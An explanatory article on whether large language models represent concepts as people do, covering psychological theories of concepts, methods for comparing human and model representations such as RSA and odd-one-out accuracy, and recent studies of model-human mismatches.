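# Do language models share human concepts, and can training make them do so?

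## Concepts in people, representations in models, and how the two are compared

Psychologists mostly use the word "concept" to mean a mental representation that a person uses to sort things, generalise to new cases and communicate. Someone who has the concept of a bird can recognise an unfamiliar species as a bird, guess that it lays eggs, and tell a friend about it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text. They compute a representation of each piece of text they process, in the form of a long list of numbers. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers want to know whether these representations have the same structure as human concepts, and whether training can make the two more similar.

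The practical worry is that a model may reach right answers using distinctions that people don't use. Suppose a model classifies anything small that flies as a bird. It will be right about robins, sparrows, chairs and most of the test questions anyone would think to write, but wrong about penguins and bats. A test of ordinary cases cannot distinguish this model from one that draws the line where people do. The difference appears only in unusual cases, which may not come up until people have started to rely on the model.

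*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems represent the same items with the same structure. It differs from aligning an AI with human values, because a model could organise animals exactly as people do and still behave badly.

### What psychologists mean by a concept

The oldest account holds that a concept is a definition. On this view, *bachelor* consists of *unmarried* and *man*, and deciding whether somebody is a bachelor means checking both. The account is attractive because a single list of conditions explains how people learn a concept (by assembling the list), how they sort things (by checking them against it), and what the concept applies to. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), describe why the account lost support. Philosophers have looked for definitions since antiquity and have found almost none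 that are uncontroversial. For example, Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as "justified true belief" in 1963, and dozens of papers later there is still no generally accepted replacement. Psychologists also objected that definitions don't explain why people treat some members of a category as better members than others.

Much of the evidence that some members of a category are better examples than others comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked 209 students to rate how well each of 50 to 60 items fitted their idea of a category, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). She did this for ten categories, including fruit, bird, tool and furniture. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which you would rather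 own. Such ratings measure *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Researchers now reuse Rosch's ratings to test language models.

Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) collects evidence that typicality affects nearly every measure of how people use categories. People confirm that an item belongs to a category faster when the item is typical. Children learn typical examples first, and adults asked to list a category's members name the typical ones first. English also marks differences in typicality: it is correct to call a penguin "technically a bird", but odd to say the same of a robin. People agree about how typical items are even where they disagree about which items belong to the category. When asked a second time whether a borderline item belongs, people change their answers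 up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, though they know that both are birds. Familiarity explains only a small part of this, since most people see rugs as often as tables but consider tables far more typical furniture. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most with its other members. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday objects, with ninety seconds for each object. The objects came from six categories of 20 items each. In four of the categories, exactly one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other foods such as bread.

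Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the weights of each item's attributes to get its family-resemblance score. The score tracked typicality closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across categories. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people feel sure that a category has a definition, even one they can't put into words, because they are thinking of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

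Correlations between ratings and attribute lists cannot show which causes which, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings, where they controlled which letters the strings shared. Strings with more family resemblance were easier to learn, quicker to identify, and rated more typical afterwards. Rosch and Mervis also had 15 people rate the similarity of every pair of items in a category, and used a scaling program to turn the ratings into a map with similar items close together. The typical items sat near the middle, and distance from the centre correlated with family resemblance at 0.89 or higher in all five categories. This result matters for work on language models because researchers can look for the same pattern in any system that places items in a space.

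Categories also come in levels, from *furniture* through *chair* to *kitchen chair*, and people favour the middle one. Adults shown a picture of a kitchen chair nearly always call it a chair. Rosch called this the basic level, the most general level at which members of a category still share many attributes, have a similar outline, and are used with the same movements. People sit on chairs in much the same way, for example, but no one set of movements applies to all furniture.

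Rosch called talk of "the prototype" of a natural category "simply a convenient grammatical fiction", although many readers had taken these findings to mean that the mind stores a prototype, a sort of average bird, and compares new things with it. She argued that the experiments had established judgements of degree, which many different mental mechanisms could produce. Exemplar theory offers one such mechanism. In this theory, people store no summary, but remember particular birds and call a new thing a bird if it is similar enough to them. Typical birds are still judged more typical because they resemble more of the remembered cases. Memories of particular examples also preserve connections that a single average loses, such as the tendency for big spoons to be wooden and small ones metal. A model that reproduces human typicality ratings has therefore matched a pattern in judgements, but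 this doesn't show whether it stores averages, instances or something else.

Prototypes and exemplars both work by resemblance, but people sometimes overrule resemblance. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Margolis and Laurence present this as the main support for the "theory theory", which holds that concepts are embedded in rough explanatory theories. Here the theory is a folk biology in which what makes something a dog lies under the surface. Prototypes also have difficulty accounting for combined concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dispute has mostly ended, and researchers accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories, sometimes for the same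 subject matter on different occasions. A model therefore has to match a set of human behaviours, only some of which depend on resemblance, rather than a single human format.

The grounded view of concepts holds that the meaning of *hammer* is tied to perception, action, emotion or social experience. In its strong form, thinking of a hammer consists of partially re-enacting seeing and swinging one, which would mean that a system that had only processed text could not have the concept. The evidence has gone against the strong form. Some patients who have lost the relevant motor abilities, along with the motor activity that other people show when they think about tools, can still name a hammer and explain what it is for. Weaker forms remain viable, since sensory and motor information clearly influences how people think with concepts. Testing is therefore needed to find out how much of the structure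 of human concepts text alone can supply.

### What a language model computes

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so "robin" might be one token and "candelabra" three or four. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This is called *next-token prediction*, and the penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text continues with "sparrow" and the model gave "sparrow" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability went to "finch" or to "carburettor".

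Shani (2026) points out in *From Found to Designed* that people's concepts are stable across encounters and individuals and combine in systematic ways, but nothing in the design of a language model requires its representations to be stable or to combine systematically. A model picks up whatever concept-like structure it has because that structure helps with prediction.

Training on text should help a language model learn which members of a category people consider typical. Linguists have long argued that the contexts in which a word appears reflect its meaning, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis, and those contexts reflect typicality too. One of Rosch's examples is a sentence about twenty or so birds that perch on the telephone wires outside the window and twitter in the morning. The sentence still makes sense if "sparrows" replaces "birds", but becomes ludicrous with "turkeys".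 Rosch found that typicality ratings predict how well a member's name can replace the category's name in such sentences, and that word frequency alone does not explain this. A system trained only to judge which words fit where would therefore have ample opportunity to learn that sparrows are more typical birds than turkeys, without having seen either.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises it using the lists of other tokens. A representation is the pattern of numbers at some point in this process. Researchers call it an *embedding* when they treat it as a point in space, with distance standing for dissimilarity.

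Older systems such as word2vec (2013) produced *static* embeddings, with one fixed point per word. A static embedding of "bat" blends the animal and the baseball bat, so its distance from "robin" depends partly on the baseball meaning. Current models produce *contextual* embeddings, in which the same word gets a different point in each sentence. This removes the blending but leaves no single representation of a word to study, so researchers have to pick one or average over many.

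A word's representation also depends on which parts of the passage the model can use. An *encoder* model, such as Google's BERT, reads the whole passage at once and learns by filling in blanks, so its representation of a word can draw on what comes before and after. A *decoder* model, the type behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting the next token, and its representation of each token can draw only on earlier ones. In "The bat flew out of the cave", a decoder's representation at "bat" therefore can't reflect "flew". A study that takes its embedding from that position may find an unclear representation of the animal because, in the sentence it chose, the clarifying words come after "bat".

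The result also depends on which layer is compared. Very roughly, early layers stay close to the form of the word and the last ones prepare the prediction of the next token, so meaning is often easier to find somewhere in between. A study that tries forty layers and reports the best one can overstate the match, because one layer may score well by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of items and scoring it on another avoids this.

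Chatbots also go through later rounds of *behavioural training*, in which people, or models trained on people's ratings, score their answers. This training targets a model's responses and does not directly target its internal representations, which may or may not become more like people's as a result.

### What it can mean to track a human concept

"The model has the concept of a bird" can mean several things, and a model can satisfy one reading while failing another.

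Sharing a concept might mean drawing the same *boundaries*. For example, a model that shares our concept of a bird would include penguins and exclude bats. This is the easiest sense to test, and the answer is often clear, but for borderline cases, such as whether a rug is furniture, people have no fixed standard to compare the model with.

On a more demanding reading, a model shares a human concept if it reproduces *typicality* within the category, meaning how good an example people judge each member to be. A model can sort every animal correctly and still rate penguins and robins as equally good examples of birds, as one would expect if it had learned the zoological definition. Conversely, a model might rank robins above ostriches as examples of birds, as people do, but also rank bats above ostriches.

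The claim may instead be about *similarities* between items, meaning how close each item is to every other. Typicality measures only how far an item is from the centre of its category. Two equally typical items can lie on opposite sides of that centre, so typicality ratings leave out much of the information in the similarities, including how members of different categories relate to each other.

Finally, the claim may be about *use in new cases*. The surgically altered dog is one example, as is any question that requires people to extend what they know to something they have not met. Similarity is a poor guide to how people judge such cases when they rely on a theory of what lies beneath appearances. This reading matters most for reliability, since the worry about unfamiliar distinctions concerns unfamiliar cases. It is also the hardest to test with a model that has seen much of the written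 record, because that record includes the standard examples from psychology papers.

### How researchers compare two systems

Comparisons of this kind long predate language models. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys them across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and complains that the fields keep rediscovering one another's methods under new names. As a remedy, it proposes describing nearly every study in terms of the same five components. In a comparison of how people and a model represent animals, the *data* are the animal names and the *systems* are the people and the model. The *measurements* are whatever the researcher can record, such as similarity ratings from the people and activations at some layer from the model. From these the researcher constructs *embeddings*, which are the inferred representations,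 and an *alignment function* turns the two sets of embeddings into a single number.

The score depends on the choice of animals, the wording of the rating task, the layer and the function, so it can change even when the people and the model stay the same. Researchers can record every activation in an open model, but they have to infer a person's representations from judgements or brain scans.

The same framework separates three aims. Some studies only *measure* alignment. Others *bridge* two systems by finding a shared space in which their representations can be compared directly. Others try to *increase* alignment by changing at least one of the systems, for example by training a model.

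Agreement in behaviour is weaker evidence of shared representations than it looks, because a model and a person may give the same answers from different representations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms, quicksort and bubblesort, which return identical lists by quite different procedures. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that either the representations differ or the step from representation to answer does.

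**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares systems by the relations among their representations. This allows a pattern of brain activity to be compared with a list of 4,096 numbers, even though the two differ in units and length and no number in one corresponds to any particular number in the other. For each system, the researcher makes a table of the similarity between every pair of items, then correlates the two tables. In an early application, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people, recording the monkeys' neurons with electrodes and the people's brains with a scanner. They found matching patterns of similarity in a visual area that the two species share.

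The usual measure of similarity between two model embeddings *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them, *x·y* / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The correlation between the similarity tables is often a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the similarities. This is appropriate for comparing ratings from 1 to 9 with cosines, since there is no reason to expect the two scales to be spaced alike.

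**Odd-one-out accuracy.** In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and chooses the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out that, unlike ratings, this task doesn't require different people to use a scale in the same way. The model's choice is the item left over when the two items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity are paired. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the person's, and guessing would get one in three right.

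The human data came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Martin Hebart and colleagues had gathered 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 online workers, which sample only a small part of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

No model can score 100% on this task, because people disagree about the answers. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but opinions split on a knife, a table and a candelabra, so any answer a model gives there will differ from many people's. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to estimate the human ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can fairly be expected to reach. Their estimate was 67.22%, give or take about one point. A statistical model fitted to the human choices reaches about 64%.

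Scores on the task are meaningful only relative to those limits. An accuracy of 50%, for example, is about halfway from chance (33.3%) to the ceiling. For correlations, researchers can set a similar ceiling by splitting the human participants into two groups and correlating one group's table with the other's. If a study reports a correlation of 0.6 with human judgements but no ceiling, the result is hard to interpret, because 0.6 would be excellent if groups of people agree at 0.65 and mediocre if they agree at 0.95.

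Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used this measure to test whether more competent models also judge similarity more as people do. They compared image-classification accuracy with odd-one-out accuracy across a wide range of vision models, which process pictures and not text. The correlation was close to zero, at 0.099. Making models larger or changing their architecture barely improved odd-one-out accuracy, but the training data and training objective affected it substantially. This is direct evidence that a system can become very good at naming objects without judging their similarities as people do, though language models need their own tests.

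**Procrustes analysis**, unlike RSA, puts the two systems into the same space. It starts with a table of each system's embeddings, with one row per item, and centres both tables on zero and scales them to the same overall size. It then finds the rotation *R* of one table, *X*, that brings it closest to the other, *Y*, by minimising ‖*XR* − *Y*‖². The remaining difference is the misfit. Two maps of the same city, one printed with north at the top and the other with east at the top, have a misfit of zero. Neuroscientists use the method, under the name hyperalignment, to bring different people's brain responses into a common space.

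A rotation preserves every distance within *X*, so it cannot create spurious agreement, but more flexible mappings can. A general linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others. For embeddings of 768 numbers, it has 589,824 adjustable values, enough to fit a small set of human judgements whatever the model had learned. Fitting the map on some items and scoring it on others guards against this. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues did so with their vision models, and found that a linear map learned from human choices substantially improved agreement on objects that were not used to fit it. This suggests that the representations already contained much of the information people use, but with the wrong emphasis.

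**Clustering agreement, corrected for chance.** To test whether a model's category boundaries match people's, a researcher can have an algorithm sort the model's embeddings into clusters and compare these with human categories. The simplest score is the share of item pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. This score overstates the match because some pairs agree by chance. Suppose people group robin, sparrow and penguin as birds and chair, table and sofa as furniture, while the model puts the penguin in with the furniture. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives 0.67, but random groupings with clusters of these sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average, or 0.51. The *adjusted Rand index* divides the model's improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.32. *Adjusted mutual information* makes the same kind of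 correction to a score based on how well one grouping predicts the other. On both measures, 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means identical groupings.

### A worked example

The four items robin, penguin, bat and chair make six pairs. Suppose people rank these pairs from most to least similar as in the table below, and a model's embeddings give the same ranking except that the top two pairs are swapped.

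| Pair | People's rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| robin–bat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| penguin–bat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| bat–chair | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| penguin–chair | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| robin–chair | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With *n* pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94, which most researchers would consider high.

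For the triplet robin, penguin and bat, people judge robin and penguin the closest pair and pick the bat as the odd one out. In the model's embeddings, robin and bat are closest, so the penguin is the odd one out. The model has grouped the two small flying animals instead of the two birds, which is the error this inquiry is meant to catch. The other three triplets all contain the chair, which both people and the model pick as the odd one out. The model's odd-one-out accuracy is therefore 75%, but its three correct answers are all on easy triplets.

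Suppose instead that the model had swapped the bottom two pairs, and so judged a robin to be slightly more like a chair than a penguin is. The rank correlation would again be 0.94, but this time the model would get all four triplets right, and nobody would call the swap a conceptual error. Swapping any two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount, regardless of their position or what the swap means.

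Larger sets of items do not fix this, and they can make it worse. Ten categories of 50 items each, about the size of Rosch's norms, give 124,750 pairs, of which only 12,250, just under a tenth, have both members in the same category. Suppose people find every pair within a category more similar than any pair across categories, and a model's table has one value for all same-category pairs and a lower one for all other pairs. The model has no information about which birds resemble which, but its rank correlation with the human table would be about 0.52. With two categories of 50 items, it would be about 0.87.

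Averages over triplets can mislead in a similar way. When Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues grouped their triplets by the property that distinguished the odd one out, they found that vision models represented food and animals well but concepts related to sport or royalty poorly. The overall accuracy did not show this difference. Researchers can easily address both problems by computing the correlation separately within each category and by building triplets from items in the same category, so that category alone cannot identify the odd one out.

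## Studies that ask models the questions put to people

The most direct way to compare a chatbot with people is to give it the same psychology experiment. The researcher sends the model the original instructions, items and response scale, repeats this several times because the model's answers are partly random, and compares the averages with the human data. Older systems could not be tested this way, so to give one a synonym test, researchers measured distances between its embeddings and counted the nearest option as its answer.

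The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. But matching answers can come from different representations. The results also depend heavily on the form of the question. Models' answers are fairly close to people's when the task is to rate a word on a given scale, but much less close when the models have to supply the content themselves.

### Listing what a word brings to mind

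Abstract nouns such as *justice* don't name anything people can point at, so on the grounded view people have to make sense of them through experiences, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed what abstract words meant to them.

One was an association task from a 2018 German study, with 293 nouns translated into English. For each noun, the model had to give, as spontaneously as possible, four "associations/situations/properties" that came to mind. The example in the prompt was *sympathy*, with the answers *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun*. A coder then classified every answer as sensorimotor (*hug*), social (*friends*), an internal state or emotion (*joy*), or a verbal association (*sun*), which covers thematically related words and other abstract terms.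 Each model went through the list ten times, to match the ten people who had answered for each noun in the German study.

The other was a clue task from a 2024 study, with 235 abstract words. Participants wrote five clues to help a partner guess the word and were told not to list whatever the word made them think of. This task had its own coding scheme, with one category for introspective content.

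In the association task, 32.5% of people's answers were internal states or emotions and 26.0% were verbal associations. The corresponding figures were 13.5% and 44.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 13.5% and 48.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 7.6% and 47.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 21 models gave a larger share of verbal associations and a smaller share of internal states or emotions than people did. Their shares of sensorimotor answers were close to the human share.

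A model could get these overall shares right and still attach emotions to the wrong words. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore correlated the human and model shares across all the words for each of the four categories, then averaged the correlations. The best score was 0.375 on the association task, against a human ceiling of 0.974, and 0.370 on the clue task, against a ceiling of 0.924. Larger models did no better than small ones. Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 0.373 on the association task, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.301.

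The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, although they came from five companies. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the score only to 0.391, so comparing a single model with a varied group of people doesn't explain the gap. The models may be alike because the companies use overlapping training data and similar methods.

Translation may have affected the size of the gap in the association task, because people responded to German words and the models to English translations, while the ceiling compares German speakers with each other. It is unlikely to be the main cause, since the clue task, with its English instructions, gave nearly the same result. The gap is smaller for concrete words but still large, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe it as specific to abstract concepts. They base this on the clue task, in which the same models scored between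 0.36 and 0.53 on 119 concrete words, but the ceiling for those words was 0.92.

### Rating words on dimensions that the researcher names

A model might write little about emotion because it has not learned which concepts are emotional. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated a 2017 experiment in which people rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, sound, emotion, morality, social content and time. For each dimension, the model read a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion" and rated its agreement from 1 to 7 for each noun.

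Here the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87, so the gap had shrunk to about 0.1. Larger models did better.

| | Associations, abstract nouns | Clues, abstract words | Clues, concrete words | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
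| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The rating task included concrete nouns, which might have made it easier, but the models also did better at rating on the 93 nouns that appear in both the rating task and the association task. On those nouns, counting only the three categories that the tasks share, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling on the rating task and 32% on the association task.

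In the rating task, the prompt specifies emotion and the model only has to give a number. In the association task, the model has to decide what is relevant to *justice*. The models evidently have much of the information about which concepts are emotional, but when the prompt doesn't mention emotion, this information influences their answers less than it influences people's. This matters for reliability because most real requests don't specify everything that is relevant. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a redundancy notice does not usually mention the recipient's feelings. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether it will take a dimension into account when nobody mentions it. However, listing four words is also an unusual task, and a model that leaves emotion out of its lists may still consider it when writing a letter.

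Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for these dimensions inside two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. They then held such features at a high value in the 4B model while it repeated the association task. Social answers rose by 14.7%, internal-state answers by 9.4%, and sensorimotor answers by about 5%. The researchers treat this as a check that the features are linked to the right kind of content. Forcing a feature on does not show how much the model normally uses it, and some of the features also responded to words outside their dimension.

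### Senses, movement and pictures

Models match human ratings better on some dimensions than on others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two published collections. The Glasgow Norms cover seven dimensions that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is. The Lancaster Norms record how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses (counting sensations from inside the body as one) and through actions with each of five body parts.

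Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings correlated less well with individual people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow dimensions (four models on seven dimensions), 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. When they compared whole tables of similarities with RSA, agreement was again highest on the Glasgow dimensions and, for the OpenAI models, lowest on movement.

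Those counts combine models that performed very differently. GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement, with no shortfall on four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. It also showed no shortfall on any of the seven Glasgow dimensions. The other three models fell short on every sensory and motor dimension. GPT-4, the strongest model, thus recovered a good deal of the sensorimotor part of human concepts, although Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone recovers the non-sensorimotor part and leaves the sensorimotor part impoverished.

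Newer models have come closer to people's ratings on the senses. In the rating experiment of Chlapanis and colleagues, the six best models correlated with people at between 0.84 and 0.89 on the sensory dimensions. Size made a great difference, with Gemma 3 scoring −0.09 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.70 with 27 billion. Movement remained a weak point, though the experiment had only one dimension for it, self-motion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite −0.06, while the relatively small Gemma 3 12B scored highest, at 0.69. Such erratic results may reflect how each model interprets the question as much as what it has learned about movement.

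Xu and colleagues suggest either that texts describe movement less often than sights and sounds, or that concepts of action depend more on having a body. More text would help with the first problem but not the second. Models don't improve steadily with size, which fits the second explanation slightly better, though a single dimension is weak evidence.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues compared them to estimate what pictures contribute. If pictures help, they should help most on dimensions that go together with vision in human ratings, such as imageability, and least on those that don't, such as taste. The improvements followed this pattern, with a dimension's tie to vision accounting for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over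 PaLM.

However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than pictures, and the analysis rests on 18 dimensions. Chlapanis and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison and found the opposite. They tested text-only Qwen3 models against versions that also process images, at two sizes. The text-only version matched human ratings better at both the larger size (0.703 to 0.517) and the smaller (0.507 to 0.457), and it also did better on the association task. The paired models may differ in other parts of their training, so this does not show that pictures do harm. But the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, close to the leading commercial models. Evidently a model can rate how visible or audible things are roughly as people do without having seen anything.

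### Whether the structure stays the same from task to task

People's concepts look much the same however psychologists measure them. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether this was also true of the models of the time. They measured the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three ways. Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch. American online workers judged which of two items was more like a third, and another group rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

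Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a map with similar items close together, then compared the maps using a version of Procrustes analysis. For people, the feature-list map accounted for 96% of the variation in distances on the triplet map and 84% on the pair-rating map. The triplet and pair-rating maps shared 72% of the variation. People's answers had much the same structure across languages, countries and tasks.

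They then gave GPT-3 the same three tasks. Its map from pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other maps. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, failed even to separate tools from reptiles when it rated pairs. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable conceptual core that they use in every task, whereas a model works out a word's meaning anew from each context, so different instructions can produce a different conceptual structure.

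GPT-3 may also have been less incoherent than it seems. Its feature lists and triplet judgments shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps, and its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's pair ratings. Most of the incoherence therefore comes from GPT-3's own pair ratings, perhaps because it was bad at using a seven-point scale. The agreement among the human maps may also be less impressive than it looks. With only two very different categories, any method that puts hammers far from lizards will produce similar maps, and two of the three human maps showed little structure within each category. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might give a different result.

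GPT-3 is now several generations old, and two studies from 2026 bear on whether newer models still behave this way, although neither repeats the three-task comparison. In *The Grounding Gap*, models from late 2025 and early 2026 were close to people on one task and far from them on another that used the same 93 nouns, which suggests that the form of the question still matters a great deal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, tested a wider range of behaviour by giving 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, 258 psychology experiments on topics such as physical reasoning, concept learning, blame and other people's beliefs. In the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. By comparison, the average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.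 Larger and newer models matched people better, but they improved far more slowly on this than on tests of mathematics and coding.

### Defining a concept and then using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that questions used to test people's understanding of a concept stop being reliable when the test-taker can be wrong in ways that people never are. A teacher can check whether a student understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition, because people make predictable mistakes. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus that match it.

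Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ. A model with some other interpretation could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, like the model that counts anything small that flies as a bird. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

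To find out how common it is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When they judged whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) They failed 40% of the time when they had to write an example that met given constraints, or edit a text to make it become or stop being an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

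Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. A model with an unusual but stable idea of a slant rhyme should still recognise the slant rhymes it writes. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. In an automated version of the test, each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded its own answers. The reasoning models had no such advantage in this version, and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself more often than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length.

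A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the premise that a correct definition proves understanding in people, since students memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them. The reply also points out that no human participants took the tests. This is the study's most serious weakness, because its central claim is that people would not make these combinations of errors. Mancoridis and colleagues defend the claim with examples of mistakes that look inhuman, but they did not measure how often people who can define a mixed-strategy equilibrium fail to construct one. The reply nonetheless guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems right for haikus but less obvious for game theory.

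The reply also halves all the published rates to undo the scaling. Mancoridis and colleagues describe scaling only the tasks on which guessing would be right half the time, so the 40% failure rates for writing and editing appear not to need halving. The classification rate is also less reliable than it looks, because some of the models' "errors" on the concepts of bias may be reasonable disagreements. The models had to judge whether the writers of Reddit posts were showing, say, naive cynicism, and their answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists.

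All seven models are at least a year and a half old, but newer ones are uneven in a similar way. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests models on puzzles that require them to work out a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. Each puzzle is based on a concept such as *above and below* or *centre*. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of ten new cases right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. With one case per puzzle, the model would have received credit for many rules it could not apply reliably.

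### What else can produce a match or a mismatch

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, list contamination among the problems in designing such experiments. Psychologists publish their norms for each word, and a model trained on them could reproduce the human ratings from memory. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other collections of ratings and got similar correlations, but those collections were also public.

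Memorisation could also distort their main comparison. Their non-sensorimotor dimensions all come from the Glasgow Norms and their sensory and motor ones from the Lancaster Norms, so a model that had memorised only the Glasgow table would show much the same decline. Memorisation is less likely to explain the difference between the sensory and motor dimensions, because both come from the Lancaster Norms. If GPT-4 had memorised that table, it should have done as well on the torso ratings as on the touch ratings.

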